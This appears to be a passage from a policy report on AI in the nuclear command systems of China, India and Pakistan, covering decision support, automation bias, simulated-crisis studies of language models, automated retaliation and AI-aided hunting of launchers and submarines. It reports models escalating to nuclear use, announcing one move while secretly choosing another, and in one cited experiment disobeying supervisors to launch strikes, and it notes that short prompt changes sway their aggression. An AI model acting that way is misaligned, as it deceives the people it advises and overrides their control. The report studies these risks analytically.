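An AI system that ranks options for India's prime minister needs a criterion, such as expected Indian losses over the next 24 hours. That criterion favours an early strike on Pakistani launchers over a telephone call to Islamabad, because the benefits of a call are harder to count. The prime minister can reject the top option but will probably choose another from the list.

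Software can also affect how quickly leaders decide. A display might show that the chance to strike the launchers will expire in nine minutes. Everyone in the room would feel pressure to decide by then, even though the deadline would depend on a guess about how fast the launchers are moving.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, warn that leaders who come to rely on AI advice may follow it with little thought, which would in effect leave the decisions to the software. People can still check the advice at several points.

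| Step | What software could do | How a person could check it | What makes the check hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting reports | Discard most of them | Read a random sample of the discarded ones | There are too many to read |
| Judging intent | Offer one explanation with a probability | Ask a team that has not seen the answer for its own | The team may use the same data |
| Proposing options | Rank a short list | Change the criterion and see whether the ranking changes | Few leaders know what the criterion is |
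| Deciding | Recommend an option and show a deadline | Telephone the other government, or wait | A missile may be on its way |
| Sending the order | Draft the message | Compare it with the leader's words and check the codes | The codes prove who sent the order, not whether it was wise |

The early checks matter most, because a launch crew that receives a valid order knows nothing about the advice behind it.

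Whoever configures the software also gains influence. In Pakistan, the Strategic Plans Division, a largely military organisation, would probably configure the software that selects what a civilian prime minister sees. In China, software might give Xi Jinping franker advice than his generals do after the purges, although the officers who choose its data and test its answers would have the same reasons as the generals to avoid displeasing him.

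### Automation bias

An officer reading 250 words a minute would need eight hours to read all of the 400 reports if each were 300 words long. In 20 minutes, the officer could read about 16. If the software had misread 20 of the 400, the officer would have a slightly better than even chance of finding at least one of the mistakes. If it had misread only one crucial report, the chance would be 4 per cent. Spot checks can therefore reveal that a system is generally unreliable, but they will usually miss a single serious error.

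People also vary in how willing they are to check. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft, with advice from either a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A leader who uses a chatbot every day but has never studied how it fails might well belong to the most trusting group. A leader who distrusts all software, by contrast, could ignore a correct warning.

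The participants were ordinary adults doing an unfamiliar task, so the experiment shows a general tendency rather than how a head of government would behave. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the general public with cadets at the US Military Academy, who are more like the officers who would use such systems. No comparable experiment with Chinese, Indian or Pakistani officers is publicly known.

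Trained crews have made this mistake in war. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, and the operators, who were the humans in the loop, had about a minute to decide whether to fire. British investigators found that the operators had been trained to react quickly and to trust the system.

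### The debate among Chinese experts

According to China Brief, Chinese specialists who favour AI advice argue that too much information could overwhelm commanders in a crisis, and that AI could screen the data quickly and give them more time. Some also want AI to generate possible responses to nuclear and non-nuclear threats. In *China and AI-Military Integration*, an Asia-Pacific Leadership Network survey of Chinese writing, Yuan (2026) adds that Chinese analysts hope AI will predict an opponent's moves and simulate how its forces would fight.

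Other specialists doubt that the advice would be good enough. One objection is that there is too little high-quality data on nuclear matters to train a reliable model. Another is that an enemy could leak a fake video of a senior leader for a rival's intelligence service to find, and a system that sorts intelligence automatically might pass the fake on as evidence of what that leader intended.

In April 2025 Zhang Gaosheng, a researcher at the foreign ministry's China Institute of International Studies, argued that putting AI into NC3 would increase the risk of nuclear escalation. He cited miscalculation, vulnerable systems and unintended escalation. His view is notably pessimistic, but it appeared in a news outlet and does not establish what the military thinks.

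The opacity of AI advice causes problems between governments as well as within them. If neither China nor the United States can tell why the other's software recommended an action, each will find the other harder to predict. A 2018 Tsinghua University report by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng centred its analysis of AI and international security on this kind of uncertainty. Yuan cites it in arguing that mutual suspicion will push states to bring AI further into their nuclear systems, even if none intends to strike first.

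Yuan concludes that Chinese analysts have fairly little trust in AI for nuclear command and want humans to remain central. They fear unexplained errors, rushed misjudgements, escalation based on corrupted data, and autonomous weapons. But they are generally confident that nuclear deterrence will remain stable, partly because states protect their forces by hardening, hiding and duplicating them. They expect AI to affect conventional weapons more than nuclear ones.

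All this is good evidence of opinion among published specialists but weak evidence of what China has installed. Yuan found little public information on the use of AI in China's NC3. China's military is also seeking AI decision support for its other operations. Staff who had used it to plan a conventional campaign over Taiwan would probably keep using it if the campaign began to threaten China's nuclear forces, whatever the journals advised.

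### Indian and Pakistani views

Indian and Pakistani experts have written far less about AI advice in nuclear decisions. In SIPRI's 2020 volume on South Asia, the Indian researcher Kritika Roy treated AI mainly as an aid to military modernisation, in areas such as surveillance and logistics. Saima Aman Sial, a Pakistani contributor, worried more about what AI would let India do to Pakistan's forces than about software advising Pakistan's own leaders.

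In September 2025, four months after the fighting with India, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the UN Security Council that AI leaves less time for decisions and less opportunity for diplomacy. This is a reasonable worry for a country with only a few minutes of warning of an attack, though raising it also served Pakistan's interest in restraining a richer rival. India is not publicly known to have made a comparable statement.

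India and Pakistan would use AI advice differently because their nuclear doctrines differ. India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so its leaders would mainly need AI to establish what had happened in an attack and which forces had survived. Pakistan's leaders might have to judge during a conventional war whether an Indian advance threatened their country's survival. That judgement depends on India's intentions, the subject on which a confident answer from AI would be least reliable.

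### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have tested what language models recommend in fictional crises. These experiments are the only large body of public evidence on AI advice about using nuclear weapons, though none involves a real military system.

#### The first experiments

Rivera and colleagues had language models play the leaders of eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. In each simulation, one of five models played all eight leaders. The model chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and was not told that it was in a simulation. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even when the simulation began without a conflict. In rare cases, they used nuclear weapons.

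The experiment had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models in the same crisis. An American carrier group faced Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan, and players could choose among 21 actions over two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. That number was 10 for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the newer models were no closer to the experts.

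Lamparth and colleagues also had the models simulate team discussions. The simulated players agreed with one another far too easily, and describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. This suggests that models may be poor at predicting how a particular foreign leader will behave.

#### Payne's tournament

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played the leader of a nuclear-armed superpower. On every turn, it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing the chosen action with a more violent one, and notified only the model whose action it had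 changed.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. Opponents reduced their level of violence after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a lesser nuclear action.

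GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It won none of its open-ended games against the other models, but 75 per cent of those with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every deadline game and in 17 per cent of the open-ended ones. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not explain the whole change. But the result suggests that testing a model without time pressure could fail to show how it will advise a leader who has ten minutes to decide.

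The design encouraged aggression, because every game had a winner and some instructions told the model that its opportunity might not come again. The 95 per cent figure therefore should not be read as a forecast of what software would advise in a real crisis. The absence of any concessions is more worrying, because a leader may never consider an option that the system does not list.

#### Advice to China, India and Pakistan

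*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large study and the most relevant to these three countries, because it names them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, produced it with Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision systems for the US government. Two specialists wrote 151 scenarios, including 76 about escalation. The researchers placed different countries in the same scenario and asked each of eight models every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

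The table shows how often the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in the escalation scenarios.

| Country advised | Lowest model | Average | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.5% | 9.6% | 12.6% |
| India | 6.0% | 11.2% | 16.3% |
| China | 6.4% | 12.3% | 19.6% |
| Pakistan | 8.9% | 19.9% | 34.6% |
| North Korea | 13.8% | 31.1% | 55.0% |

Nearly all of these answers were threats. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2 per cent of its escalation answers.

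Jensen and colleagues point out that Pakistan's higher rate is not necessarily a bias, because Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use. In a smaller follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its no-first-use policy. The models seem to have learned each country's reputation from their training text. This could cause problems if the reputation is out of date, or if an Indian system used such a model to predict what Pakistan would do.

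The choice of model mattered even more. For Pakistan, GLM had the highest rate and ERNIE the lowest, and Chinese companies developed both. A government could thus get nuclear recommendations four times as often just by switching suppliers.

The same model also often gave different answers to the same question, which an adviser who asked only once would not discover. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

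The study has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether officers would have been more consistent. It also used multiple-choice questions in English. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it 19 per cent of the time, often to combine options or attach conditions to them.

#### How easily the advice changes

A model's advice can vary with the language it is told to reason in. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed nation whose opponent could not retaliate. In one version, the nation was already winning and had no need to strike. Given the question in English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese.

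Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition, which is unsurprising in a game where launching always won and carried no penalty. Touchent tested only English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, so the effect of reasoning in Chinese, Hindi or Urdu is unknown. A safety test in English would still be weak evidence about a system that Chinese officers used in Chinese.

Users can also make models less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the 2024 eight-nation game with a small model, Mistral-7B. Reducing the randomness of its output almost to zero cut its average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security work were premature.

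The study tested only one model, with ten runs for each change, and did not measure whether the calmer advice served the nation's other goals. If fewer than 50 extra words can make a model much calmer, a commander who wants a bolder adviser could presumably get one with a similarly short addition.

#### From a chatbot to a military system

A military decision-support system would differ from the chatbots in these experiments. Its developers might train it on classified reports and war plans, connect it to live data and block it from recommending nuclear use. Officers could question its answers instead of accepting the first one. An invented crisis also lacks much of what leaders rely on, such as private messages from the other side and personal knowledge of the other side's leaders.

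Still, armed forces adapt general models. Elbaum and Panter note that American agencies already use business versions of familiar chatbots. Yuan cites reports that China's military uses DeepSeek, a general-purpose Chinese model, to control robot dogs. Further training may not remove all of a model's earlier tendencies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment on 12 models in which some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. Better reasoning did not solve the problem.

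The rates in these experiments therefore cannot give the probability that a Chinese, Indian or Pakistani system would recommend a nuclear strike. The experiments are more useful for identifying faults to test for. Before installing such a system, a government would want to know whether the system's advice changes when someone repeats the question, translates it or adds a deadline, and whether it ever proposes a concession.

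### Automated retaliation

Automated retaliation goes beyond advice, because a machine would order or release a nuclear strike if certain conditions were met. It appeals most to a government that fears decapitation, an attack that kills its leaders before they can give an order. An enemy has less to gain from killing those leaders if retaliation no longer depends on them.

#### The Soviet precedent

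The Soviet Union built such a system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, and put it into service in 1985. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), it monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it detected one and could not reach the top leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, later explained more of the procedure. Leaders would switch the system on in a crisis. Sensors would look for signs of nuclear explosions, and the system would check whether its links to the high command still worked. If they did not, authority would pass automatically to duty officers in a deep bunker, who would decide whether to launch special rockets. These would automatically broadcast the order in flight to the surviving nuclear forces.

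A fully automatic version would have to be extremely reliable. If a war started by mistake is as bad as one started by a decapitating attack, the system reduces the total risk only if its yearly chance of starting a war by mistake is smaller than the reduction it brings in the yearly chance of attack. For example, if it cut the chance of attack from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, its chance of starting a war by mistake would have to be below one in 2,000 per year. Demonstrating that with 95 per cent confidence would take about 6,000 years of faultless operation. Switching the system on only in crises would give it less time to make a mistake, but false alarms are also more likely then.

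#### The evidence against a Chinese version

There is no public evidence that China has a system like Perimeter. Cunningham found no sign of delegated launch authority or automated decisions there, and the army's newspaper has argued against automated retaliation. Yuan writes that Chinese specialists see no clear sign that nuclear states plan to apply autonomous systems to their nuclear weapons.

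China's warhead storage is stronger evidence because it does not depend on what anyone chooses to publish. An automatic order would achieve little if the warheads were still in a mountain depot and their guards were waiting for instructions. Automation would also weaken the Communist Party's central control of the weapons.

None of this rules out a secret system. Perimeter had been in service for more than eight years before Bruce Blair revealed it to the American public in 1993. China's new silos also weaken the argument based on warhead storage, because missiles kept ready to launch could respond to an automatic order. China seems unlikely to have a system like Perimeter at present, but outsiders might not notice if it built one.

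Pakistan arguably has a stronger motive to automate than China, because a single attack could hit its top civilians and generals. But it could more simply give standing instructions to trusted officers elsewhere, which would require no sensors or software. India has promised to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation and already has alternate chains of command, so it has less to gain from automation.

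#### Automated threats

A state could also use automation to make a threat more believable. If Russia threatened to attack a nuclear-armed country for defending an ally, the threat might sound like a bluff, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. The threat would be harder to dismiss if Russia had automated the decision to attack and could not easily reverse that.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on British members of parliament and the public. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens Britain and other NATO countries with nuclear attack if they help. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), their full report of the experiment, describes a survey of 800 British citizens in September 2023. All 800 first answered questions about a baseline scenario. About 400 then read a version with an ordinary nuclear threat, and the rest read one in which an automated system would carry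 out the threat. Those who read about the automated threat found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

The results from members of parliament extend the finding beyond public opinion to people closer to real decisions. But everyone in the experiment could assume that the system existed. In a real crisis, Russia would have to convince its opponents that the system existed, that it worked and that nobody could secretly turn it off. Proving this might also show them how to disable it.

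The finding could apply to Pakistan, whose threat to use nuclear weapons against an Indian invasion is similarly hard to believe because India could retaliate. So far Pakistan has relied on the Nasr missile to make the threat believable. Automating the threat might persuade India to stop, but it might equally persuade India to attack the control system first.

### Whether AI would give leaders more time

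Software can finish staff work sooner. Supporters of AI advice often say this would give leaders more time to think, but leaders could instead use the time saved to respond faster. The Chinese writing that Yuan surveys lists shorter decision times both as a benefit of military AI, because they allow a faster response, and as a risk.

AI could save only a little time in a missile attack. If it cut the assessment and call from three minutes to one, Xi would have about 20 minutes instead of 18 to decide on a reply to an American intercontinental missile, and eight instead of six for a missile launched from a submarine. The extra two minutes could be enough for a radar to confirm the satellites' warning, but if China does not require its commanders to wait for that confirmation, it might launch sooner instead.

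If India or Pakistan launched a missile at the other, AI could not realistically save enough time for leaders to make a considered decision before the missile landed. AI could help much more in the days before an attack. If it cut eight hours of reading to one, staff could spend the other seven checking the summary against the original reports, asking a second team for its view and telephoning the other side.

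Each government would also have to consider how its rival was using AI. Pakistan might learn that Indian planners could now prepare a strike in one hour instead of eight. It could not tell whether they would spend the seven hours saved on checking, so it might disperse its launchers earlier as a precaution. India would then have less time than before to interpret that movement, perhaps with the same software.

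## AI as a threat to hidden forces and command networks

AI can put pressure on a nuclear command system without being part of it. If leaders fear that an enemy's software could find their missiles, submarines or command posts, they have a reason to fire sooner, disperse their weapons earlier or let more officers launch them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that nuclear states in this position will move towards hair-trigger alert and take ambiguous signs of attack more seriously. They may do so even if their weapons are still well hidden, because leaders act on how vulnerable they believe their forces are.

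Cunningham and Fravel warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015), before most of today's AI existed, that threats to China's ability to retaliate could push it to build a larger force or adopt launch on warning. China has since enlarged its arsenal and built most of what it would need to launch on warning. This fits their prediction, although China may also have had other motives.

### Searching for a mobile launcher

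A road-mobile launcher is a heavy lorry that carries a missile and raises it to fire. Suppose a satellite photographs one leaving its garrison at 50 km/h. If the launcher could drive in any direction over open ground, it would be somewhere in a circle with an area of π × (50t)² square kilometres after t hours.

| Time since the sighting | Farthest distance | Area to search | Roads in that area |
|---|---|---|---|
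| 10 minutes | 8 km | 220 km² | 37 km |
| 30 minutes | 25 km | 1,960 km² | 330 km |
| 1 hour | 50 km | 7,850 km² | 1,340 km |
| 3 hours | 150 km | 70,700 km² | 12,000 km |

The last column uses China's average road density of 0.17 kilometres per square kilometre, as calculated by Li (2007) in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*. A launcher weighing more than 50 tonnes can rarely leave the roads, which helps the searcher. But China's official road total has more than tripled since then, partly because it now includes village roads.

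The age of a sighting depends on the satellites' revisit time (the gap between passes) and on how quickly the image reaches someone who can use it. The US National Reconnaissance Office has launched nearly 200 small spy satellites since 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO's Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations*. The office's deputy director said in December 2025 that the satellites had cut the time between collecting and distributing data from hours to less than ten minutes, and that it should eventually fall to seconds. Cutting a delay from three hours to nine minutes would shrink the search area from 70,700 square kilometres to about 180.

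The launcher also keeps moving while the weapon is in flight. Li estimates that an American submarine missile fired from 4,000 kilometres away would take 14 minutes to arrive, and assumes that its 100-kiloton warhead would destroy a launcher within about 2.9 kilometres. Under Li's formulas, an attacker would need about 12 warheads to cover the roads that a launcher could reach at 50 km/h if the road network is average, and about 25 if it is very dense. Li concluded that the United States could spare enough warheads to destroy 20 such launchers if it knew where they all were when it fired. Launchers therefore have to hide as well as move. A conventional missile destroys a much smaller area, so an attacker using one would need to update its target in flight or keep an aircraft overhead.

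Image recognition could help pick out the launcher from other traffic. For example, if the search area contained 5,000 other lorries and a program mistook one in 200 of them for a launcher, there would be 25 false targets. If the defender had also sent out nine convincing decoys, the attacker would have about 35 candidates for one real launcher, or 3,500 for a force of 100 launchers.

AI may be more useful for studying a brigade's habits over several years than for following a lorry in real time. If old images showed that the brigade always used the same 40 launch sites, an attacker could watch those sites and ignore most of the surrounding area. The defender could respond by using new sites or driving into a tunnel with several exits.

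### What models of tracking have found

Cameras cannot see through cloud, so following a launcher continuously would require radar. Li modelled an American plan for 21 radar satellites that would detect moving vehicles from the change in frequency of their echoes. Li found several ways to break the track:

- Three-storey buildings beside the road could leave a satellite with less than a one-in-four chance of seeing the launcher. Trees on both sides could hide it almost completely.
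- A launcher driving across the radar's line of sight would look stationary and disappear from the display, typically for 36 to 100 seconds. If this happened at a busy junction, the radar might then follow the wrong lorry.
- A flat-sided cover could deflect the radar beam. Reducing the launcher's radar cross-section from 10 square metres to 0.2 would raise the number of satellites needed from 21 to 200.

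In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MacDonald used computer simulations and reached a similar conclusion. Tracking would take 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and cheap countermeasures could still defeat it.

These conclusions are less secure now that the United States can launch satellites in large numbers. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that satellites built to track moving ground targets could start launching as soon as 2028. By September 2026 the US Space Force had set up its first operational unit for tracking moving targets from space, according to Aviation Week's *USSF Preps First Space Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches*. With more satellites, it is more likely that at least one has a clear view of the road, and AI might recognise a launcher when it reappears after being out of sight. However,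 no publicly known test has shown that satellites can follow a launcher whose crew is trying to hide it.

A large programme to find launchers is only weak evidence that its sponsors expect to find them all. In FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), Bracken argues that the United States, China and Russia are searching partly to learn how to combine AI with other military technology, and that each fears falling behind.

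#### How many missiles might survive

Other models estimate how many Chinese missiles would survive a first strike. Wu (2020) found in *Living with Uncertainty* that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. Wu inferred that China feels it can deter an attack even with very little certainty that it could retaliate.

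CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* applies Wu's model to 2025 and 2035. It finds that China could not expect any of its silos to survive an American nuclear strike in 2025, and that only two or three silo missiles would survive in 2035 even if China loaded all its new silos. Very few mobile missiles would survive an attack in peacetime. If China had already dispersed them, at most 22 launchers would survive a strike in the 2030s, with fewer than 30 working warheads. The mobile missile estimates depend heavily on how likely American sensors are to detect a launcher, which outsiders cannot measure. The silo estimates assume that China does not launch before the American warheads arrive.

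Even if these estimates are right, 30 warheads could destroy many American cities. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay from June 2026, points out that a disarming strike must prevent launch on warning and find every missile submarine and mobile launcher, all at once. If an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and these chances were independent, five would survive on average. The attacker would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying them all. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one.

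In practice the chances would not be independent. A stolen deployment plan could expose every launcher, and one good decoy design could fool the recognition software every time. An attacker could not know which of these would happen, so even a government with excellent AI would be taking a huge risk.

### The evidence from Iran

Israel's war with Iran in June 2025 tested how well mobile missiles can hide. Israel attacked Iran's launchers after years of intelligence work, which included smuggling drones into the country. Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of the force, according to CSIS. Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves of retaliation but only tens in the later ones.

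The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN that about half of Iran's launchers were intact after five weeks, though that count may have included some buried underground. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, said that Iran still fielded about 70 per cent of its launchers and had regained access to about 90 per cent of its underground missile sites. American commanders had too few bunker-busting bombs, so they had often sealed the entrances instead of destroying what was inside.

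These campaigns show that finding some launchers can greatly reduce an enemy's missile fire, but they fell far short of what a disarming nuclear strike would require. The attackers also had weeks to search a country with weak air defences. It is unclear how much AI contributed to either campaign, because the attackers also used spies, aircraft and drones.

If its tunnels were sealed, China could dig out its launchers and retaliate days later, as its policy allows. Pakistan has more reason to send its launchers out early, because it could not use a buried missile to stop an Indian invasion already under way. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026) predicts that the war will tempt North Korea to send its launchers out early too, and warns that its enemies might see this as escalation.

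### Whether AI could make the oceans transparent

Submarines are harder to find than lorries. They are not confined to roads, and cameras and radar cannot detect them far below the surface. Searchers rely mainly on sound, which bends and fades as it travels through water of different temperatures. An hour after losing contact with a submarine, they have to search a wide circle of sea at a range of depths.

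AI could help detect submarines by separating their faint machinery noise from the sounds of ships, waves and animals, and by combining data from many cheap sensors. In 2020 a group at the Australian National University led by Roger Bradbury judged that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s, because new sensors would outpace efforts to hide submarines. China Brief reports that Chinese specialists disagree with one another about this. Some think large numbers of underwater drones could watch the narrow passages submarines use and follow the submarines from there. Others reply that nobody could deploy enough drones to cover the open ocean.

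Drones could monitor a strait for submarines more easily than a whole sea. If a drone could detect a quiet submarine 5 kilometres away, about 25 of them could form a line across the 250-kilometre Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines. Covering the whole South China Sea, about 3.5 million square kilometres, would take roughly 45,000. The drones would also need power for months at sea and a way to report from underwater.

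How easily a submarine can be found depends as much on its noise as on the searcher's software. CSIS describes China's Type 094 as two orders of magnitude noisier than its American and Russian counterparts. If that means 100 times the sound power, and the sound spreads evenly in all directions, a sensor could hear a Type 094 from ten times as far away as it could hear those submarines. About 450 drones could then cover the South China Sea. China can reduce the danger by keeping its submarines in protected waters near its coast, but CSIS calculates that even China's newest submarine-launched missile could not reach most of the United States from there.

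India has only a few missile submarines, and those armed with K-15 missiles, which have a range of about 750 kilometres, would have to approach Pakistan's coast to fire them. Pakistan's diesel-electric submarines are quiet on battery power but have to come near the surface periodically for air. India's patrol aircraft could search for them then, or near their few ports. Because both fleets are small, losing one submarine would be serious, and during a conventional war commanders might interpret an ordinary submarine search as an attack on their nuclear forces.

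### Whose forces are most exposed

| Country | Easiest to find | Hardest to find | Rival best able to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Silos, garrisons and submarines in port | Dispersed mobile launchers | United States |
| India | Air bases, garrisons and submarines in port | Submarines at sea and dispersed launchers | China |
| Pakistan | Air bases, garrisons and submarines in port | Dispersed launchers | India |

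China has the most powerful rival but also the most territory in which to hide its forces. The one-hour search area of 7,850 square kilometres is about 1 per cent of Pakistan and less than 0.1 per cent of China. CSIS notes that the United States would also have to keep many warheads in reserve against Russia, that its conventional cruise missiles cannot reach the most distant silos, and that its aircraft might not be able to fly safely over China.

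India has less reason to fear a disarming attack. China has many imaging satellites and long-range missiles and could use them to threaten Indian bases, but there is no public evidence that it plans to destroy India's arsenal. Pakistan has fewer satellites and less money than China, so it would have much more trouble finding India's dispersed launchers.

Pakistan is probably the most exposed of the three to a regional rival. *Imagining a Future Arms Control and Disarmament Regime in Asia* (Akiyama, 2026) describes a debate over whether India wants the option of attacking Pakistan's nuclear forces, citing a 2019 article by Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang. India has acquired more accurate missiles, better surveillance and missile defences. But the satellites it is adding would not follow Pakistani launchers continuously, and India would have to find nearly all the launchers to protect its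 cities. India's no-first-use promise is also a reason to doubt that it has such a plan, though Pakistan does not trust the promise.

Pakistan could respond by building more launchers, which would make India's search harder without giving anyone new authority to fire. Dispersing launchers early and giving crews advance instructions would cost less but weaken negative control.

### Entanglement at China's missile bases

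Where nuclear and conventional forces are entangled, an attacker can threaten nuclear weapons without looking for them. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in a 2018 article that Akiyama summarises that even a limited conventional attack on a command system shared by both forces could make a government fear losing its ability to retaliate, and so push it to escalate early.

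China's missile bases, which control both nuclear and conventional brigades, show how this could work:

1. In a war over Taiwan, China fires conventional missiles at American airfields in Japan.
2. American software searches satellite images and radio traffic for the launchers and the headquarters supporting them. It finds a DF-26 unit but cannot tell which kind of warhead the missiles carry.
3. American forces bomb the launchers, the headquarters and a communications site. A nuclear brigade at the same base loses some of its links.
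4. China's Central Military Commission cannot tell whether the United States is trying to protect its airfields or to disarm China. It disperses other nuclear units and sends out warheads.
5. American satellites detect the convoys, and officers in Washington wonder whether China is preparing to use nuclear weapons.

AI could make this more likely by helping the United States find and attack more sites in the first days of a war. A program that ranks targets by how many missiles they can fire would not rank a shared headquarters lower unless its designers had made it account for nuclear risk. With good intelligence, the same software could mark nuclear sites for commanders to avoid.

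Escalation is not inevitable. If a base headquarters is lost, orders can bypass it and still reach its nuclear units. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian strategic bombers with drones, and Russia did not reply with nuclear weapons. But Russia still had hundreds of missiles on land and at sea, so the attack did not threaten its ability to retaliate. China has fewer warheads ready to use, so it might react more strongly.

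#### Chinese fears and the reply

Wu (2013) observed in *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations* that Chinese scholars mostly study whether China's weapons would survive an attack, while Western scholars worry more about escalation. Chinese concern about survival now extends to AI. According to China Brief, a 2021 article in *PLA Daily* warned that drone swarms could attack launchers, command networks and warning systems, giving the attacker "unilaterally assured destruction". Other Chinese specialists reply that small drones cannot break open hardened silos and lack the range to hunt launchers or submarines in remote areas.

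In a 2018 Tsinghua report described by SIPRI, Chen and Zhu replied more broadly that a state can offset an enemy's better AI by strengthening its silos. It could also use AI to hide its forces, with software that predicts when satellites will pass, chooses a wooded route and generates false radio traffic around decoys. An image classifier can also make mistakes that no human analyst would, and a defender who discovered one could build decoys to exploit it.

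Launchers that have already left their bases are probably easier to hide than to find, unlike silos or submarines in port. Li points out that if China is confident its launchers can escape tracking, it can also move them in peacetime without warheads. If American claims about satellites, even exaggerated ones, persuade China otherwise, it may put warheads on the launchers.

### Cyber operations and the problem of intent

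An enemy could also threaten nuclear forces through the computers that connect them. Governments have strong reasons to spy on each other's NC3, since spying could give them early warning of an attack. But a spy who can read messages may also be able to block or alter them. A defender who finds an intruder may therefore be unable to tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack.

The most detailed joint work by Chinese and American specialists on this danger is by Perkovich, Levite and colleagues (2021), in *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*. The Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies organised the project. Its authors single out four situations:

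- one state spies on the core of the other's NC3;
- it spies on a shared network that also supports nuclear forces;
- it attacks a shared network for conventional reasons, without meaning to affect nuclear forces;
- a government that already suspects its opponent also fears that its own NC3 is vulnerable.

Chinese technicians might find foreign code on a network that carries both conventional and nuclear messages during a crisis. If they disconnect the network, they may cut off some of their own forces. If they leave it running, the intruder might disable it later. The Central Military Commission could move to other links, but it might also raise the alert level or send crews instructions in advance while it still could.

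The technicians might also blame the wrong country. Perkovich and colleagues describe a cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in which Russian hackers left false clues pointing to North Korea. A third state or a terrorist group could use a similar deception to set China and the United States against each other.

Secrecy makes such operations harder to control. The officials who run NC3 and those who plan cyber operations often work separately, so a spying team may not know how its target would interpret an intrusion. Perkovich and colleagues recommend that senior officials review each operation's intended effects, its possible side effects and what would happen if the other side discovered it. Each government could do this alone and in secret, which makes it the most practical of their proposals.

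Chinese specialists cited by China Brief expect AI to find weaknesses in nuclear systems faster, but also to help defenders find and repair them. Analysts at China's National University of Defense Technology warn that a rapid attack could increase pressure to use nuclear weapons, especially in a state that plans to launch on warning. Su and colleagues write that AI could give even states without nuclear weapons new ways to disrupt an opponent's NC3. Backup networks with separate equipment would help against all of these threats, because leaders who lost one link would not have to act immediately.

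Chinese participants generally welcomed the idea of a formal promise by China and the United States not to enter each other's core NC3, but most of the Americans thought it inadvisable or impractical. The Americans placed more emphasis on each government controlling hackers on its territory. The Chinese doubted this was feasible in the political climate of the time.

Under one version of the promise, a government that found an intruder in an important nuclear network would notify the other government, which would be expected to withdraw. Neither side would have to list its secret systems in advance. But the complaint would reveal that the network was important and that the defender had detected the intrusion. The intruder might also not have known that the network carried nuclear messages, especially if it had entered through a conventional system.

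## AI in conventional fighting between India and Pakistan

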